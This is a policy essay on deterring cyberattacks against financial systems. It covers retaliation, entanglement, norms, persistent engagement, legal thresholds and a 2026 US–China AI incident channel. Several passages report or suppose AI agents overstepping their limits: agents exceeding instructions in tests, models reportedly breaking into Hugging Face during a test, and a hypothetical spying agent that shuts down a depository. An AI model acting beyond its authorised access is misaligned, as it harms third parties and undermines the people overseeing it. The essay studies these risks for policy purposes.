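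Critics point out that close trade did not prevent the First World War. Nye replies that most European leaders expected a short war with limited costs, and might have chosen differently if they had foreseen the collapse of their empires. His account of Japan in 1941 is more worrying, because Japan traded with the United States, but its leaders came to fear that an American embargo would strangle the country unless they took a risk. Trade ties can therefore restrain a government until an opponent starts to cut them. Russia and China have also built alternatives to SWIFT, which slightly reduces what they would lose if the financial system were disrupted.

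Entanglement matters least for countries with few economic ties. Nye quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who worried less about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". Even in a country with a lot to lose, the officials who order an attack may not have to deal with the economic damage, so a military cyber unit and a central bank can judge the same operation very differently.

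Norms are shared expectations about what states should not do, and a state that breaks one may lose allies and influence. In the 1950s, American commanders regarded small nuclear weapons as fairly normal, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that defending Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, would require them. Eisenhower rejected the advice. Decades without nuclear use have since made it much harder for any leader to break with that practice.

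Norms do not stop everyone. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after agreeing to ban them, and both Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons. Banning types of cyberweapon would be even harder, because the same program can have both legitimate and harmful uses, and an inspector could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Nye therefore thinks a taboo on attacking certain targets is more promising. Like punishment, a taboo requires some attribution, because a state's reputation suffers only if others think it was responsible for the attack.

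### A simple condition

Suppose a government thinks its attack has a chance *q* of succeeding. If the attack succeeds, the government gains *B* but suffers harm *S* from the damage to its own economy. The operation costs *c* whether or not it succeeds. There is a chance *p* that other states identify and punish the attacker, and the punishment costs it *R*. The government holds back if

*q*(*B* − *S*) − *c* < *pR*.

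The left side is the expected gain before any punishment, and the right side is the expected punishment. Threats of retaliation work through *p* and *R*. Good defences lower *q* and raise *c*, and a fast recovery also lowers *B*. Entanglement raises *S*. Norms mostly raise *R*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *q* = 0.5, *B* = 10, *p* = 0.3 and *R* = 10. The expected punishment is therefore 3 in every row.

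| State | *S* | *c* | Expected gain before punishment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 8 | 0 | 1 | holds back |
| Isolated | 2 | 2 | 2 | holds back |
| Isolated | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | attacks |

The entangled state does not attack even if the operation is free, but the isolated state is deterred only if the operation costs more than 1. Cheaper attacks could therefore lead the isolated state to attack.

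AI agents might lower *c* by doing work that now requires a large team. They might also raise *q*. If the isolated state's *c* stayed at 2 but its chance of success rose to 0.8, its expected gain would be 4.4 and it would attack. The entangled state would hold back even if success were certain and *c* were zero, because its expected gain would be only 2. If a state would lose more than it gained from a successful attack, a more reliable agent would make attacking less attractive, because it would make that loss more likely.

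Agents could also lower *p*, because an operation with fewer people is harder to expose. If *p* fell to 0.1, the expected punishment would be 1, and the isolated state would attack even at a cost of 2. Defenders' agents would strengthen deterrence if they stopped more intrusions or shortened outages. An agent that often exceeded its instructions might raise *S*, because the damage could spread to systems the attacker's own banks use.

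Nobody has measured any of these terms for a real government. AISI's estimate of $85 for an attempt on its simulated network covers only the computing, which is a small part of *c* for an operation that also needs planning, intelligence and secrecy. The gain, *B*, is also likely to change in a crisis, and might rise from 10 to 20 if a government thought a successful attack would help it avoid losing a war. The entangled state's expected gain would then be 6 minus the cost of the operation, and it would attack if that cost was below 3.

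### The attack on Iraq that did not happen

The United States reportedly dropped its 2003 plan to attack Iraq's financial system by computer for fear of global chaos, according to GovConWire's *Bush Administration Had 2003 Plan For Iraqi Cyber War* (2009). *Euro Banks Held Off U.S. Info Bombs* (2004) cites Aviation Week magazine as reporting that French firms had built much of Iraq's electronic infrastructure, and that American planners were concerned about parts of the European banking system, including cash machines.

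*Cyber War Could Cause Global Collateral Damage* quotes Randy Abrams of the security company ESET, who could not imagine an attack that affected only the Iraqi government's money. He expected such an attack to be "pretty devastating" for foreign companies doing business in Iraq, and thought damage outside the country was the real concern.

Iraq could do little to punish the United States, which was about to invade it anyway. If the reports are right, the planners were therefore worried about *S*, which in this case included harm to allies. The decision is useful evidence that entanglement can restrain even a much stronger country. But it is a single case, known mainly from press reports. The United States also had other ways to defeat Iraq, and a government without a strong army might have accepted the risk.

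Similar restraint has had causes other than fear of the enemy. Former officials told Nye's sources that the laws of war, and doubts that anyone could quickly check the damage, may have kept the United States from using cyberweapons against Iraqi air defences in 2003 and Libyan ones in 2011. According to Brookings' *Quick Thoughts on the U.S. Government's Refusal to Use Cyberattacks in Libya*, the Obama administration also reportedly worried that a cyberattack would count as "hostilities" under a US law limiting the president's power to wage war. A government with fewer legal limits would not share that concern.

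The 2026 missile strike on Bank Sepah's security centre is consistent with the entanglement explanation, since neither the United States nor Israel depended on Iran's banks. A missile's effects are also easier to confine to one building than a cyberattack's.

### Promises to leave financial data alone

In July 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, which included Russia and all the other leading cyber powers, agreed on voluntary peacetime norms, including that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. G20 leaders endorsed the group's report. That December, an attack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Many suspected Russia, and if it was responsible, it broke the norm within five months of agreeing to it.

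In March 2017, a year after the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors warned that malicious use of information technology could "undermine security and confidence and endanger financial stability", but they did not define malicious use.

Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) wanted states to go further. In *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they proposed that states promise not to intentionally manipulate financial institutions' data or algorithms, or knowingly support anyone who did, in peacetime or in war. States would also promise to help stop such an attack if it came from their territory or their citizens, as far as their laws allowed.

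The proposal would cover integrity attacks but not availability attacks, though Maurer and colleagues suggested that the G20 commission a report on whether to add the latter. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because a state could say its agent altered the records by accident while spying.

If states promised to help investigate attacks, a victim would not have to prove who was responsible on its own, and a government that refused to cooperate would look suspicious. But a government that had ordered an attack could pretend to help, or hand over records that pointed to a criminal gang.

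Maurer and colleagues argue that large powers already avoid manipulating financial data, so the promise would only make existing restraint explicit. The lack of known cases supports this, but such attacks may have been too difficult. Maurer and colleagues also accept that a few states with little stake in the world economy might attack anyway, but they think the other states would then be more united and have a clearer basis for retaliating. *Beyond Denial*, from the Stimson Center, another think tank, also links accountability to deterrence, and says accountability includes a duty to punish violations collectively.

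As far as is publicly known, the G20 has not adopted the proposal. The wars over Iran suggest that a promise meant to hold in wartime would be easily broken, since Iran openly declared banks in the region to be targets. Its announcement also covered physical attacks, which a norm about computer data would not have addressed.

### The case for persistent engagement

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017), in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, argue that deterrence doesn't suit cyberspace, where rival states are in "constant contact", always operating against one another's networks. A threat to retaliate after a serious attack does little to stop an opponent who makes daily gains through smaller operations.

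They propose "persistent engagement", or continually working against opponents in cyberspace instead of waiting to respond to an attack. According to a summary by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), these operations would give the United States advantages and could also allow it to begin defining responsible behaviour. For example, if American hackers found the computers from which a foreign team planned to attack a bank, they might disable them first. This would raise *c* and lower *q* in the condition, whether or not the threat of punishment is credible. Miller and Pollard's *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) describes the idea as a central part of US Cyber Command's strategy.

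Jasper's University of Reading thesis is similarly sceptical of the older approaches, finding that retaliation, denial and entanglement all lack the capability, credibility and communication needed to change attackers' behaviour. It recommends "active cyber defence", which combines resilience with measures to disrupt the attacker.

Nye replies in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that persistent engagement can itself strengthen deterrence by making operations more burdensome for an opponent. A later paper that Fischerkeller co-wrote, *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, also gives deterrence a role alongside defence and persistence. The two sides now disagree mainly about which approach should come first.

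The sceptics' argument is most convincing for theft and espionage. Years of criminal charges and sanctions have not stopped North Korea from stealing cryptocurrency. Disabling a major clearing house would be much more serious, and Nye quotes the scholar Jon Lindsay's view that deterrence "works where it is needed most" and usually fails elsewhere. The public record fits this view, though the difficulty of disabling a clearing house could explain the record equally well.

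A drawback of persistent engagement is that it puts each side's hackers inside the other's networks, where defenders may be unable to tell whether an intruder is there to watch, to block an attack or to prepare one. If both sides use AI agents for this work, there could be many more such encounters, with fewer people monitoring each one.

### When a financial attack counts as force

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force and lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack", a higher threshold. Lawyers generally judge a cyber operation by its consequences, not the tools it uses. In Nye's account, an operation counts as an armed attack only if it destroys property, or injures or kills people. By that test, a cyberattack that stopped share trading for a day would not qualify, though one that blew up a power station could.

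It is unclear whether a large financial disruption would count as a use of force or an armed attack. The Tallinn Manual records a disagreement among its experts about a cyber attack that crashed a major stock exchange. Some thought financial losses could never amount to an armed attack, while others thought catastrophic effects might be enough. In 2019 the Dutch government said it could not rule out that a cyber operation with very serious financial effects would be a use of force. France said that one causing considerable economic damage could even be an armed attack. Most governments have been less specific, and a former head of US Cyber Command said there was "no international consensus on a precise definition of a use of force".

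Below that threshold, a victim can still expel diplomats, impose sanctions or take other measures that international law allows, but military retaliation would be difficult to justify. An attacker might therefore try to stop a market for long enough to do damage but not long enough to provoke a war. This would be a considerable risk, because the attacker can't reliably predict how long an outage will last or how banks will react in a panic.

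Governments could announce exactly how much financial damage they would treat as an armed attack. This would make their threat of retaliation clearer, but Nye notes that specifying responses too precisely encourages opponents to stay just below the next threshold. If a government said it would respond with force to a three-day outage, an attacker might aim for two days. A vague threat avoids this problem but is easier to misread.

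### An agent's mistake during a crisis

Suppose two countries are in a naval stand-off, and one has sent an AI agent to copy records from the other's securities depository. The agent makes a mistake that shuts the depository down. The spying government did not intend this, but its opponent sees its market fail during a confrontation. Rid and Buchanan pointed out that even a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something bigger or an accidental result of reconnaissance. The opponent's officials would have to choose among similar explanations, probably within hours.

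The government that sent the agent could explain the mistake, but only by admitting that it had been spying. Its opponent might not believe the explanation, and the government might not yet know what its agent had done. A third country could make matters worse by staging an attack that seemed to come from one of the two rivals.

A human intruder can also interrupt a service by mistake. AI agents add to the danger because they work faster than officials can consult one another and have sometimes exceeded their instructions in tests. A government can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve any step that might interrupt a service, but this slows the operation, and the agent would have to recognise such steps in advance.

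Some analysts argue that cyberweapons make any crisis more dangerous because each side wants to strike first. Nye doubts this because victims can repair the damage and retaliate by other means, so a government can wait to use its cyberweapons without losing its chance to respond. He wrote that there was little evidence either way, because no full-scale cyberwar had taken place. In finance, his argument depends on how fast operators recover. Leaders will have more time to investigate if the market reopens the next morning with accurate records.

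### The American and Chinese alert channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

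The two governments have published few details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The level of seriousness that would warrant an alert is also unclear.

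The channel would suit an accident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. If an American model did the same to a Chinese clearing house, the US government would have good reason to call Beijing before anyone there suspected an attack. A spy agency whose AI agent had broken something would be much less willing to report it. Even so, a government that feared a war might make the call despite the embarrassment.

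The United States reportedly used such a link eight days before the 2016 election to warn Russia about its hacking. The two countries had set up the line for major cyber incidents. The hacking then seemed to slow, and the Obama administration counted this as a success for deterrence, but critics said that Russia had already achieved its main aims. States can therefore use a channel to make threats as well as to explain themselves, but the message may arrive too late to matter.

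Before the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the dialogue would also involve sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had recommended a modest exchange of this kind, focused on shared technical risks such as cyber threats, instead of an arms control treaty. A treaty looks unlikely for now because the two presidents were far apart on binding rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

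After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that a person should always be involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he regarded this as one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement might not restrict much in cyberspace. An intelligence service could argue that disrupting a payment system is not a military action. An attack could also meet the requirement for human involvement if people approved the main decisions, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

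The channel also covers only two countries, both of which depend heavily on world trade. It does not include Russia, Iran or North Korea, so an American official who suspected one of them of causing an outage would need another way to ask.
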